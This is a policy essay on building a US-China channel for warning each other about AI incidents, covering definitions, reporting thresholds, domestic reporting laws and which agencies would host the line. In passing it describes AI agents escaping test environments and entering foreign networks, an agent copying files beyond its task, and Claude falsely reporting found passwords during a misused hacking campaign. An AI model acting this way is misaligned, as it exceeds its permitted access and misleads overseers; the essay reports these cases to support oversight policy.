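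The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include the United States but not China, defines an AI incident in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to property, communities or the environment, or a breach of human rights or of laws protecting, for example, labour and intellectual property rights. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so is an "AI hazard".

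The OECD's definition of an AI incident is broad, which suits its aim of helping countries count and compare harms. It is too broad for an emergency channel, because a biased hiring program would qualify. It also leaves out an agent that has escaped but not yet done any damage. The OECD would class that as only a hazard, although a warning would be most useful at that point. The OECD has a separate definition of a "serious" incident, but disruption to infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to meet it, so a port whose cranes were working again the next afternoon would not qualify.

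*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* defines an AI incident with this channel in mind. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published its provisional recommendations after the Beijing summit in May 2026. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and so "requires an urgent large-scale response". An escaped agent can qualify before it does damage, because the event only has to endanger life or property. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually gets worse, because they are not discrete events.

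Elmgren and Koh would also leave "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" to other mechanisms. But if Chinese officials had already decided that the runaway agent was an American operation, they would consider the incident state-attributed, and the channel would close just when the US government most needed to say that it had not ordered the operation. The exclusion makes better sense as a limit on the sender. A government should not use the channel to accuse the other of an attack, but it should always be free to use it to deny ordering one.

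Bessent defined reportable incidents as national security threats in September, then as serious incidents involving each country's own models in November. Between those statements, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported him as saying that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state actors for cyber or biological threats.

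One advantage of tying the duty to a country's own models is that the warning would usually come from the country where the developer keeps its records. But it is unclear what makes a model a country's own. Most leading Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and run them. If a gang in a third country uses one to attack an American hospital, the incident involves a Chinese model, but the Chinese government will probably know less about it than the hospital does. The duty would not cover Ruhl's third-country model, since it belongs to neither side.

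*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) suggests a looser standard than any of these. It mainly proposes regular technical meetings, but adds that the governments might also commit to contacting each other between meetings about an "extraordinary or urgent development". Diplomats could easily agree on that phrase, but a duty officer couldn't tell from it which incidents to report.

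### What each side would know, and could say

A definition of a reportable incident is useful only if someone in the sending country knows about the incident and can describe it without doing harm. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. How much a country could report within that limit depends on the kind of incident.

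Quite a lot could safely be reported about an ordinary technical failure in civilian infrastructure. Suppose an AI system balancing supply and demand on a power grid makes a bad decision and blacks out a province. The grid's operator would know first. It could say that the fault was its own, when it began and when power should return, but it would not want to explain exactly how the grid failed, since that would help anyone who wanted to cause another blackout.

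Most failures of this kind don't belong in the channel, because nobody abroad is affected or under suspicion. They would belong if the damage crossed the border, or if the government's precautions, such as cutting international network links or putting forces on alert, might alarm the other side. Even then, a public statement may be enough. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in many countries. The fault had nothing to do with AI, but it looked like an attack to many people until the company's chief executive said publicly, within hours, that it was not one.

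Unexpected autonomous behaviour across a border has the strongest case for being reported. The developer can be the first to know if it monitors its models well. Otherwise the victim may find out first, or nobody may notice, as in the Medicare case. The sender could name the company, the time, the network addresses the agent used and the systems it entered. Disclosing the software flaw that let the agent in is riskier. The victim needs to know about the flaw to fix it, but American hospitals may be running the same software, and the Chinese government would then know how to break into them. A first message could give the addresses to block and leave the flaw for later.

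One incident of this kind involved both countries. According to Brown, Bessent told Axios that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped convince China that the technology was very powerful. Chinese investigators who found such data on its way to an American AI company could easily suspect espionage. Anthropic's staff would be best placed to tell them that no American had asked for it.

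It is harder to say whether the theft of a model's weights would be reported. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer would probably discover the theft, though perhaps late. Elmgren and Koh include theft by third parties, such as non-state thieves stealing weights that then spread uncontrollably around the world. The government could say that a model with dangerous hacking abilities was out of its developer's control, and that attacks made with it were not necessarily American. But it would also be telling its main rival that a copy of a leading American model was for sale somewhere.

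A duty to report thefts of model weights would also fall almost entirely on the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander describe China's models as almost all open source, and there is little reason to steal a model that anyone can download. Elmgren and Koh say that the channel should give neither side an asymmetric advantage, and a duty that China would hardly ever have to meet is difficult to reconcile with that. California's law on frontier AI counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The channel could have a similar limit and exclude a theft until there was some sign that the thief was using the model, or about to use it, in a way that could hurt the other country or be blamed on the wrong government.

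Attacks by non-state actors may be the easiest incidents to agree on, because both governments say they worry about criminals and terrorists using AI. The company whose model the attackers use may be the first to know, from its records of their accounts. If they run an open model on their own machines, there may be no company with such records, and the victim learns of the attack only when it happens. The reporting government could share the method of attack and how to recognise it, but sharing suspects' names would be harder. Beijing regards some exiled dissidents as terrorists, and an American official would not want to send it a list of suspects that turned out to include them.

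States also hire private hackers, so an assurance that criminals carried out an attack may be narrowly true but misleading. In 2024, leaked documents showed that i-Soon, a Shanghai company, had been selling hacking services to Chinese police and security agencies. AI-assisted crime is now so common that the channel could carry only attacks that threaten many lives or that the victim might blame on the other government. Bessent has not always treated such attacks as a shared problem. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said that the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

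### When the other government is the suspect

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. The company investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts and warned the victims. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in which it said it had high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

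The group had told Claude that its members worked for a legitimate security company and were carrying out defensive tests, and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The group targeted about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Claude sometimes reported that it had found working passwords when it had not.

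This was misuse of an AI system with serious consequences across borders, and an American company knew about it first. But it is hard to see what the US government could usefully have told China. If Anthropic was right, the Chinese state already knew. A message would have been in effect an accusation, Beijing would have denied it, and the group might have learned how it was detected. Governments already have other ways to accuse each other of hacking, such as indictments, sanctions and public statements, and they use them often. If the channel carried accusations too, the receiving office would have to treat every message as the possible start of a dispute, and its lawyers would want to review each one before anyone acted on it.

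Anthropic did not publish the technical evidence for its attribution, and some security researchers complained. If the attribution was wrong, or if the group had worked for the state before but acted on its own this time, China would have had an attack to disown and a good reason to use the channel. So Elmgren and Koh are right to exclude attacks that the sender blames on the receiver, provided the receiver can still start a conversation itself.

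### Military systems

The proposals disagree most sharply about whether to include military malfunctions, such as a drone that loses contact with its swarm and heads for a Chinese destroyer. The first argument for including them is that they are dangerous. Officers on the destroyer may have a minute or two to decide whether to fire, and armed people are involved from the start. The force that owns the drone could immediately tell the Chinese that the drone was not acting on orders and that nobody would interfere if they shot it down.

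The idea also has support in both countries. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government until 2021, suggested an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems. Ruhl writes that it was modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between US and Soviet warships and aircraft. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has cited the same agreement as a model for managing US-China competition. In September 2026, *Nuclear Experts Offer China and US Solutions for AI Risks* (Wright, 2026) reported that experts had called for a shared framework to reduce the risk of an AI-triggered cyberattack or nuclear strike. Proposals that month also included a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

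Another argument for including military systems is that armed forces buy models from the same companies as civilian customers do. If the channel covered only civilian systems, an official might have to find out whether an agent was working on a military contract before reporting an incident, and a long silence would be a hint that it was.

The objections are mostly practical, and I find no good answer to the secrecy objection in the proposals. A notice that a drone has failed reveals its location to the other side, and perhaps also that jamming made it fail, which could encourage the other side to jam the next one. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel because military institutions are more likely to have their contacts cut off when relations sour. A malfunctioning drone would also fit under the separate crisis communication memorandum that the two armed forces are to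 sign. The analyst Paul Triolo had suggested defining red lines for "autonomous military escalation", but MacCarthy and Schonander thought even that was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase of the talks.

The Shenzhen meeting may have made it more embarrassing to send a warning about a military system. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne. A government that reported that its drone had opened fire without orders would be admitting to something very close to what its leader had promised to prevent. But if both sides take the promise seriously, a statement that no human ordered the shot means more than it used to, because the sender is admitting a failure by its own standard.

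On balance, military malfunctions seem better left to the military line, where officers who know the equipment can talk to each other. The civilian office would still need permission to say that a military system is involved and that a call on the military line is coming. Otherwise, an incident could go unreported because each office assumed the other was handling it.

### Setting the threshold

After choosing which kinds of event to report, the governments would still have to decide how severe one must be. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated brief, suggests low thresholds, under which governments would report any AI incident that kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs more than $200,000, or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour.

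Numerical thresholds like these are easy to apply, but they would cover many irrelevant incidents. A collision between a driverless taxi and a family car could meet the injury threshold. In early 2024, fraudsters used AI-generated video of company managers to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into paying about $25 million, 125 times the proposed limit. No one would mistake either event for an act of war. If a low threshold produced 500 messages a year, and only one concerned an event that the receiver might take for an attack, an officer who treated every message as routine would be right 499 times. Officials would also be admitting a failure to a rival each time they sent a message, and would soon find reasons to send fewer.

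Elmgren and Koh's threshold, the need for an "urgent large-scale response", is at the other end of the range. Years could pass without an event that met it. By then the people who set up the channel would have moved on, and the first real message would arrive in the middle of a crisis, at an office that had never handled one. Elmgren and Koh recognise this problem and propose three tiers of use, with regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel in working order. This design seems right to me, because staff can practise on test messages and minor technical news, so the threshold for an emergency warning does not have to be low just to keep them busy.

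The two governments could also define "serious" using the scales they already have. The United States adopted a scale for cyber incidents in 2016 that runs from zero to five, and treats level three and above as significant. China grades emergencies in four levels, and its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But these scales measure harm to the country doing the grading, so if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, an American official might correctly record no harm to the United States.

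### A rule from public health

Public health officials have faced much the same problem. Under the International Health Regulations, which countries revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, governments must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that could concern other countries. Most outbreaks wouldn't, and a fixed list of diseases and case numbers would miss new diseases, so Annex 2 of the regulations contains a flow chart for deciding which outbreaks to report.

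A few diseases go straight to notification, even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For a longer list, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always work through four questions. They do the same for any other event that might be of international concern, even if they don't know the cause:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
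2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

A country must notify the WHO if it answers "yes" to at least two of the questions. The question about restrictions is the most relevant to AI because it concerns how other governments may react, not how dangerous the disease is. A mild outbreak can still need reporting because neighbours might close their borders over it.

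A version for the incident channel could ask about harm, surprise, reach and misreading:

1. Harm: has the event seriously hurt people or disrupted essential services, or could it soon do so?
2. Surprise: did the AI system do something that its developer or operator neither ordered nor foresaw?
3. Reach: has the event affected systems or people in the other country, or is it likely to?
4. Misreading: could the other government reasonably take it for a hostile act by this one?

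Copying the two-answer rule unchanged would make too many incidents reportable. Of the six possible pairs of "yes" answers to the four questions, two are too broad. Surprise and reach would require a report whenever an agent ignored its instructions and copied a few pages from a Chinese shopping site. Harm and surprise would require a government to tell its rival about domestic accidents that nobody abroad had noticed. The other four pairs look sound. Harm and reach cover a danger to both countries, such as a terrorist group using AI to make a pathogen, even if nobody would blame a government for it. Misreading paired with any of the other three covers the events the channel is mainly for.

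In the made-up case, no warning is due when the runaway agent gets out of the company's test environment, because the only clear "yes" is to the question about surprise. When the agent enters the first Chinese server, the answers on reach and misreading also become "yes". An American official who knew the facts would send the warning then, before the hospital lost its records.

The channel could also adapt the regulations' lists of diseases. A very short list could name AI events that must always be reported, such as an agent that its developer cannot stop and that is active in the other country's networks, or any AI system that has got into missile-warning networks. A confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights could go on a longer list of events that officials would always have to consider but not always report. The regulations also let a country consult the WHO about an event that does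 not have to be notified, and a similar option would let the duty offices practise on real but minor cases.

There is some evidence that officials applying Annex 2 recognise most notifiable events but would also report many that don't need it. For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Thomas Haustein and colleagues sent descriptions of ten fictitious outbreaks to the national offices responsible for notifications, and about three quarters of the offices replied. An expert panel judged five of the ten events notifiable, and typically about 80 per cent of the offices agreed. For the other five, only about half agreed that no notification was needed.

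For the incident channel, reporting too much is probably better than reporting too little, since an unnecessary message does little harm and a missing one might do a great deal. But the health officials were deciding whether to tell an international organisation, while officials using this channel would be telling the government most likely to exploit the information. They would also find it hard to judge whether an incident could be mistaken for an attack, because they would have to guess what a rival will think. The two governments could find out how much their judgements differ by repeating Haustein's exercise with ten made-up AI incidents, answering separately and then comparing results. This would take a few days and reveal no secrets.

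### Two definitions and four events

Elmgren and Koh's definition and Bessent's latest one both cover the runaway agent once it has hit the hospital and the port. They differ on less clear-cut events. The table applies them to a break-in like the Medicare one but at a Chinese health agency, the data that Kimi sent to Anthropic, Ruhl's third-country model, and the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. The last column gives the result of the adapted health rule.

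| Event | Elmgren and Koh | Bessent | Adapted health rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| American agent copies files from a Chinese health agency | No: it calls for no large-scale response | Yes, if copying the files counts as serious | Yes: surprise, reach, misreading |
| Kimi sends sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic | No: no clear danger to life or property | Yes, if serious, with China as the sender | Yes: surprise, reach, misreading, with the United States as the sender |
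| A third country's model breaks into infrastructure systems | Yes | No: the model belongs to neither side | Yes: harm, reach |
| Chinese state-sponsored group uses Claude to break into about thirty organisations | No: a state-attributed attack | Yes: a serious incident involving an American model | Yes on the questions alone: harm, reach |

The two definitions give different results in every row. Elmgren and Koh's high threshold leaves out the break-in at the health agency, even though it is a good example of an accident that looks like spying. Bessent's wording has the opposite weakness in the Kimi case, where it would make China responsible for reporting an incident that an American company was better placed to explain. A simpler rule would ask for a warning from whichever government has the facts, regardless of who built the model. This would also cover the third-country case.

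The adapted rule gives the wrong result for the espionage campaign. The answers on harm and reach are both "yes", so an American official following the rule would have to inform Beijing of an attack that the official believed Beijing had ordered. Before counting the answers, officials should apply the exclusion that Elmgren and Koh proposed, under which a message goes through a different channel if the sender thinks the receiver was responsible for the incident.

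## How an incident would reach the officials who send warnings

Officials can't report an incident they haven't heard of, and most incidents would begin inside a company. In the hypothetical case, an engineer in California may have the explanation. For it to reach Beijing, the company has to tell a public authority, that authority has to tell the federal government, and an official in Washington needs both a line to Beijing and permission to use it. American law requires only the first of these steps, and often doesn't require even that. Chinese law requires incidents to be reported upwards within hours, but it mostly binds organisations that suffer an incident, not the ones whose AI systems cause it.

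### From an American company to Washington

The main American law on reporting AI incidents is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied to developers of frontier models since January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an "appropriate" authority, such as a police force with jurisdiction. The developer has to work out which authority that is, and there is no obvious choice when an AI agent is loose in a Chinese hospital's network.

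Companies can file their reports confidentially through the Office of Emergency Services' cyber centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not require the developer to identify which systems the model got into or in which country, though Chinese officials would want to know both immediately. Members of the public can file reports too, so in principle the Chinese hospital could report the incident to California itself.

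California law allows but does not require the office and the state's attorney general to send reports to the federal government, and they must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The only information the office must pass on is an anonymised annual summary for the legislature and governor. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

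The definition of a critical safety incident is a bigger obstacle than the deadline. An event qualifies if death or bodily injury results from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, or from the developer losing control of the model. It also qualifies if a catastrophe results, which in this law means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Finally, it qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. On the public facts, the Medicare break-in meets none of these conditions, so OpenAI apparently had no duty to tell California about it.

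The runaway agent would qualify as a reportable incident under SB 53 if a patient came to harm because doctors couldn't read the records. But the company is in California and might not hear about a patient harmed in China, so it could have a legal duty to report without knowing it. If the company only runs an agent built on somebody else's model, it has no duty under SB 53 even if it learns of the harm, because the law covers the developers of frontier models and not their customers.

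New York will require faster reporting. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, says that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 27 March 2026. The act gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, instead of the attorney general, whom the original bill named. Banks have already had to report cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours for years.

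The form covers the same four things as California's, according to the wording quoted by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. New York took much of this part of its law from California, so its office is probably also allowed, but not required, to tell Washington. It is not entirely clear when the 72 hours begin. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, written about an earlier version, counts them from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. On that reading, a company that was still investigating could say that its time had not started. OpenAI wanted more facts before it wrote to Australia, and took 29 days.

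No federal statute appears to require a developer to report an AI incident as such. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of the largest models share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In 2022 Congress told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. That duty falls on victims, so it would not apply to an American developer whose AI agent had broken into a Chinese port.

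The federal government instead has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department. Elmgren and Koh note that CAISI is the government's main point of contact with frontier developers and has agreements with the major ones to test their models before release. The agreements are voluntary, and a test before release would not necessarily reveal what a model did in training, as in the Medicare case. The government's AI Action Plan also gives CAISI a role in setting standards for responding to AI incidents, which is a different task from receiving reports of them.

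If a large AI company accidentally shut down a Chinese port, its executives would probably call somebody senior in Washington long before any reporting deadline, because they know whom to call and would want help. Such informal calls are likely to matter most in a spectacular case. They are much less dependable when an incident seems minor to the company, such as a few files copied from a statistics server, but Chinese investigators might take that kind of incident for spying.

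### From a Chinese company to Beijing

China's rules are national and much quicker. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead regulator of the internet and AI, issued measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November that year. They sort incidents into four grades of severity and require reports of the top three. The deadline depends on who has suffered the incident:

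- An operator of critical information infrastructure, such as the network of a major port or power grid, has one hour to tell its sector's regulator and the police. If the incident is in the top two grades, the regulator has another half an hour to tell the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security.
- A central Party or government department has two hours to tell its own cyber office, which has one more hour to pass an incident in the top two grades to the CAC.
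- Any other network operator has four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, which again has one hour to pass on the serious ones.

If everyone follows the rules, the CAC learns of a serious incident within an hour and a half to five hours of its discovery. It's hard to tell from outside how well operators comply, but the measures set heavier penalties for those who report late or conceal an incident that does great harm.

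These rules would work well for the made-up case, in which China is the victim, but less well if a Chinese company's agent broke into the systems of a hospital in Ohio. The measures define an incident by the harm to networks, systems and data, and grade it by factors such as how long a system is down and how many people lose a service. A Chinese developer whose own servers were running normally might conclude that nothing reportable had happened. China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to covering the Ohio case, since they require providers to report users they find breaking the law with their services. Those rules cover a gang using a Chinese chatbot to write malicious code, but not an agent acting on its own, because it is not a user. They also don't help if the gang has downloaded an open model, because no provider is monitoring its use.

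The inclusion of AI security incidents in China's 2025 national emergency plan is more of a political signal than a reporting route. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan jointly. It gives officials a category for these incidents, which the Australian government lacked when OpenAI's email arrived. Elmgren and Koh read the plan, together with Xi's recent references to "technological loss of control", as a sign that Beijing is starting to see the risk much as Washington does. But the plan organises the response to emergencies at home, and it doesn't clearly oblige a company to tell anyone about harm its model has done abroad.

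### The first day

Suppose the runaway agent breaks into the hospital group and the port at hour 0, and everybody notices immediately. Suppose also that the incident is serious enough to count under every law, and that New York's law is already in force. These assumptions favor the American side, because its deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident or decides that one occurred. The table shows the legal deadline for reporting at each stage.

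| Hour | In China, where the damage is | In the United States, where the explanation is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The port, if it counts as critical infrastructure, tells its regulator and the police | Nothing due |
| 1.5 | The regulator tells the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security | Nothing due |
| 4 | The hospital group, if it is an ordinary operator, tells the provincial cyberspace office | Nothing due |
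| 5 | The provincial office tells the CAC | Nothing due |
| 24 | | The developer tells an "appropriate" authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 72 | | The developer tells New York's Department of Financial Services |
| 360 | | The developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services |
| No deadline | | Somebody tells the federal government |

By midnight in Beijing, five hours after the break-in, the CAC knows that the damage to a port and a hospital group came from an American address. Its leaders would start weighing a response then and would want to decide most of it that night, while the agent was still spreading. The first American reporting deadline, if it applies at all, falls 19 hours later, and that report might go to a police department in California. The developer could legally wait until the third day to report to New York and until the fifteenth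 to report to California.

None of this delay has a technical cause. When OpenAI's agent reached the live internet in September 2026, the alarm reached human reviewers at the company within 18 minutes. A company with monitoring that good could get the basic facts to Washington before the Chinese port's first report was due.

The deadlines for companies also limit what the two governments could reasonably promise each other. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, the undated brief with the very low thresholds, would have each government report within 48 hours of an incident. The United States could not be sure of meeting that deadline while its own companies have 72 hours or 15 days to report. Meeting it would be especially hard if the 48 hours ran from the incident itself, since OpenAI took 54 days to write up the Medicare break-in internally.

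In the reverse case, if a Chinese AI agent broke into the hospital in Ohio, the hospital might have three days to tell a federal agency, and the Chinese developer might have no clear duty to tell anyone. US officials would be slower to learn of the break-in, which would at least delay any retaliation. Chinese officials might not know there was anything to explain until the Americans asked.

Elmgren and Koh admit that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but argue that the governments should set up the channel anyway, because mature reporting systems could take too long to develop. That seems right, partly because the governments can use a channel to ask questions as well as to send warnings. If Beijing sent Washington the network addresses at hour 5, CAISI could phone the developer and have it check its records. For this to work at three in the morning, CAISI would need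 a list of people at each company who answer the phone at that hour and have the authority to search the records.

The easiest fix on the American side would be to add a clause to CAISI's existing agreements committing companies to call within an hour or two of learning that their model had got into systems abroad. This would not need an act of Congress, and it could cover incidents like the Medicare one that fall below California's definition. A federal rule would also cover companies that refuse the voluntary clause or have no agreement with CAISI. SB 53 already allows for such a rule, since California can let developers satisfy its reporting duty by meeting an equivalent federal standard.

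### Who might hold the line

The host has not yet been chosen. In China, both the Commerce Ministry and the Foreign Ministry have spoken for the dialogue that the channel belongs to. 吴 and 冯 (2026) reported the Foreign Ministry's remarks for Xinhua in *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead for the United States, with CAISI supplying technical knowledge. State already runs the American end of the nuclear notification link with Moscow, and they expect its new Bureau of Emerging Threats to handle AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Its Chinese counterpart would be the Foreign Ministry, working with the CAC. The ministry has some experience with AI diplomacy, since Sun Xiaobo, who heads its arms control department and coordinates its work on AI, co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. It lacks technical expertise, but the CAC has it and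 knows the developers because it oversees the security assessments models undergo before release. Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the CAC lead, which would put the Americans in closer contact with technical experts.

Both technical partners have ties or duties that might worry the other side. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also controls exports of AI chips. AsiaOne reported that three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the department moved to further restrict China's access to chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether a detailed account of a failure at a Chinese AI company would reach the people who decide what that company can buy. The CAC censors the Chinese internet. These are reasons to have diplomats speak for each side, with technical staff beside them.

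The case for the Treasury is that its secretary, Scott Bessent, created the channel, in talks that left out chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent can reach Trump and has a working relationship with He Lifeng, who sits on the Politburo, the Party's leading body of about two dozen people, and far outranks a foreign ministry official. If a warning needed a quick political decision in Beijing, He's team might get one sooner than anyone else the Americans could call.

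But Bessent and He also argue about tariffs. Their truce was due to come up again when Trump and Xi met at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne. If the trade talks went badly, a warning line run by the same two teams could easily be suspended. It would also depend heavily on two individuals. The economic teams are probably better as sponsors of the channel, who step in if lower officials get stuck, than as the people on duty.

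Armed forces have command centres staffed around the clock and officers who understand weapons. But contacts between the two militaries are the easiest to cut off in a dispute, and the two countries' defence chiefs differ in rank. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that Pete Hegseth in May became the first American defence secretary to accompany a president to China. Hegseth talked with Defence Minister Dong Jun at the state banquet, but the two do not appear to have met separately. CSIS thought this was probably because the United States has long tried to avoid suggesting that China's defence minister is the right counterpart. The ministry manages foreign contacts, while the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the forces. An American officer who reached the ministry might therefore still not have reached anyone who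 could stop a ship.

A second military line would also add little to the crisis memorandum that the two armed forces are to sign, but no civilian office in either country has a line for AI incidents.

The undated brief instead names two technical bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) and the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese research institutions. Their experts would understand each other quickly and could usefully compare methods between incidents. But the Chinese association is not a government office, so the White House would give little weight to a statement from it that China had not attacked a port.

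### What civilian officials could say

The strongest objection to civilian hosts is that they may not know what their own country's military and intelligence agencies are doing. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, a State Department spokesman, who apparently had not been told the truth, insisted that there had been no deliberate attempt to violate Soviet airspace. A day later Nikita Khrushchev announced that the pilot was alive and had confessed. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, and its Foreign Ministry took twelve days to confirm it. Outsiders still don't know whether the ministry's officials were unaware of the test or were waiting for permission to discuss it.

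An AI incident raises the same difficulty, because a useful warning has to include two different statements. The first is that a company's agent did this, at these times and from these addresses, which a civilian office can say from the company's records alone. The second is that no part of the government ordered it. The State Department could say that honestly only after asking the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which dislike answering such questions even when they were not involved, because if they confirm that every time, any refusal to answer will be taken as an admission.

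Civilian hosts could send the company's facts immediately and send the denial once the other agencies had replied. Without the denial, the first message would reassure Beijing less, but it would help Chinese engineers block the agent and give investigators something to check. The civilian office would also not have to vouch for agencies it has no power over.

A military officer inside the civilian office would help with the second message. At the American nuclear centre, the deputy director is by tradition a senior Air Force officer who serves under a State Department director. Elmgren and Koh offer the centre as a model, but their AI version gives the deputy's post to CAISI. That provides technical knowledge but removes the person who could ring the Pentagon and be believed. The office has room for both a CAISI official and a military officer. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident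 Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take more account of the military side. They propose a standing dialogue with subgroups for technical officials, industry, and cybersecurity specialists from both military and non-military bodies, while existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones. It makes sense to involve military specialists in cyber incidents, where it is hardest to tell a company's agent from a state's.

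Officials with the authority to speak about weapons do not always know about them. Bessent, a finance minister, announced the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, evidently with the president's permission to speak about weapons but no responsibility for any. Xinhua's account of the same meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. An American duty officer who relied on Bessent's version in a message about a drone could not be sure that the Chinese official reading it had been told of such an agreement.

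### How far Chinese officials need clearance

No duty officer in either capital could tell the other government "this was not us" without approval. An American official would need it from the State Department's leaders and very likely the White House. Chinese officials have less discretion and would need approval from the Party as well as the ministry.

The Party's 2019 regulations on requests and reports require its organisations to refer major questions of national security, diplomacy and defence to the Central Committee. Chinese diplomats have long worked by a maxim associated with Zhou Enlai, the first premier of the People's Republic, that an official's authority in foreign affairs is limited. The Foreign Ministry answers to the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, and the CAC is the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. Xi chairs both commissions. Elmgren and Koh note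 that the CAC is both a Party body and a state body, and recommend that it take part in the channel as a state body. This might make the arrangement easier to defend in Washington, but the same officials would be involved and would answer to the same superiors.

Elmgren and Koh hope that the CAC could pass notifications to technical staff without first sending them up the political chain. This is quite plausible for incoming messages, since forwarding a list of American network addresses to the engineers defending a port commits China to nothing, and no sensible leader would want it to wait. Outgoing messages are less likely to bypass political approval. If a Chinese company's AI agent had disabled a hospital in Ohio, the warning would be an admission to the United States by the Chinese state, and it's difficult to imagine a bureau director sending it at night on their own responsibility.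 A minister's approval might be enough for a small incident, but the decision would probably go to Xi or the people immediately around him if the incident had killed Americans or involved the armed forces.

Under China's reporting deadlines, the CAC would get the facts within hours. But no published rule sets a deadline for deciding what to tell a foreign government, or indicates whether the CAC's closeness to the leadership would speed up that decision. China could therefore be much faster than the United States at finding out what had happened, but slower to tell the other government.

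Leaders on both sides could shorten the wait by approving some kinds of message in advance. The nuclear centres work this way because treaties specify what they must send. For AI incidents, leaders might let duty officers acknowledge any message, pass on technical facts from a company and say that an investigation has begun, but keep for themselves any statement about who ordered what. An officer in Beijing could then take less than an hour to send Washington the internet addresses to block, and a denial that Beijing had ordered the activity could follow once a sufficiently senior official approved it.

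## What a warning would say and how it would be sent

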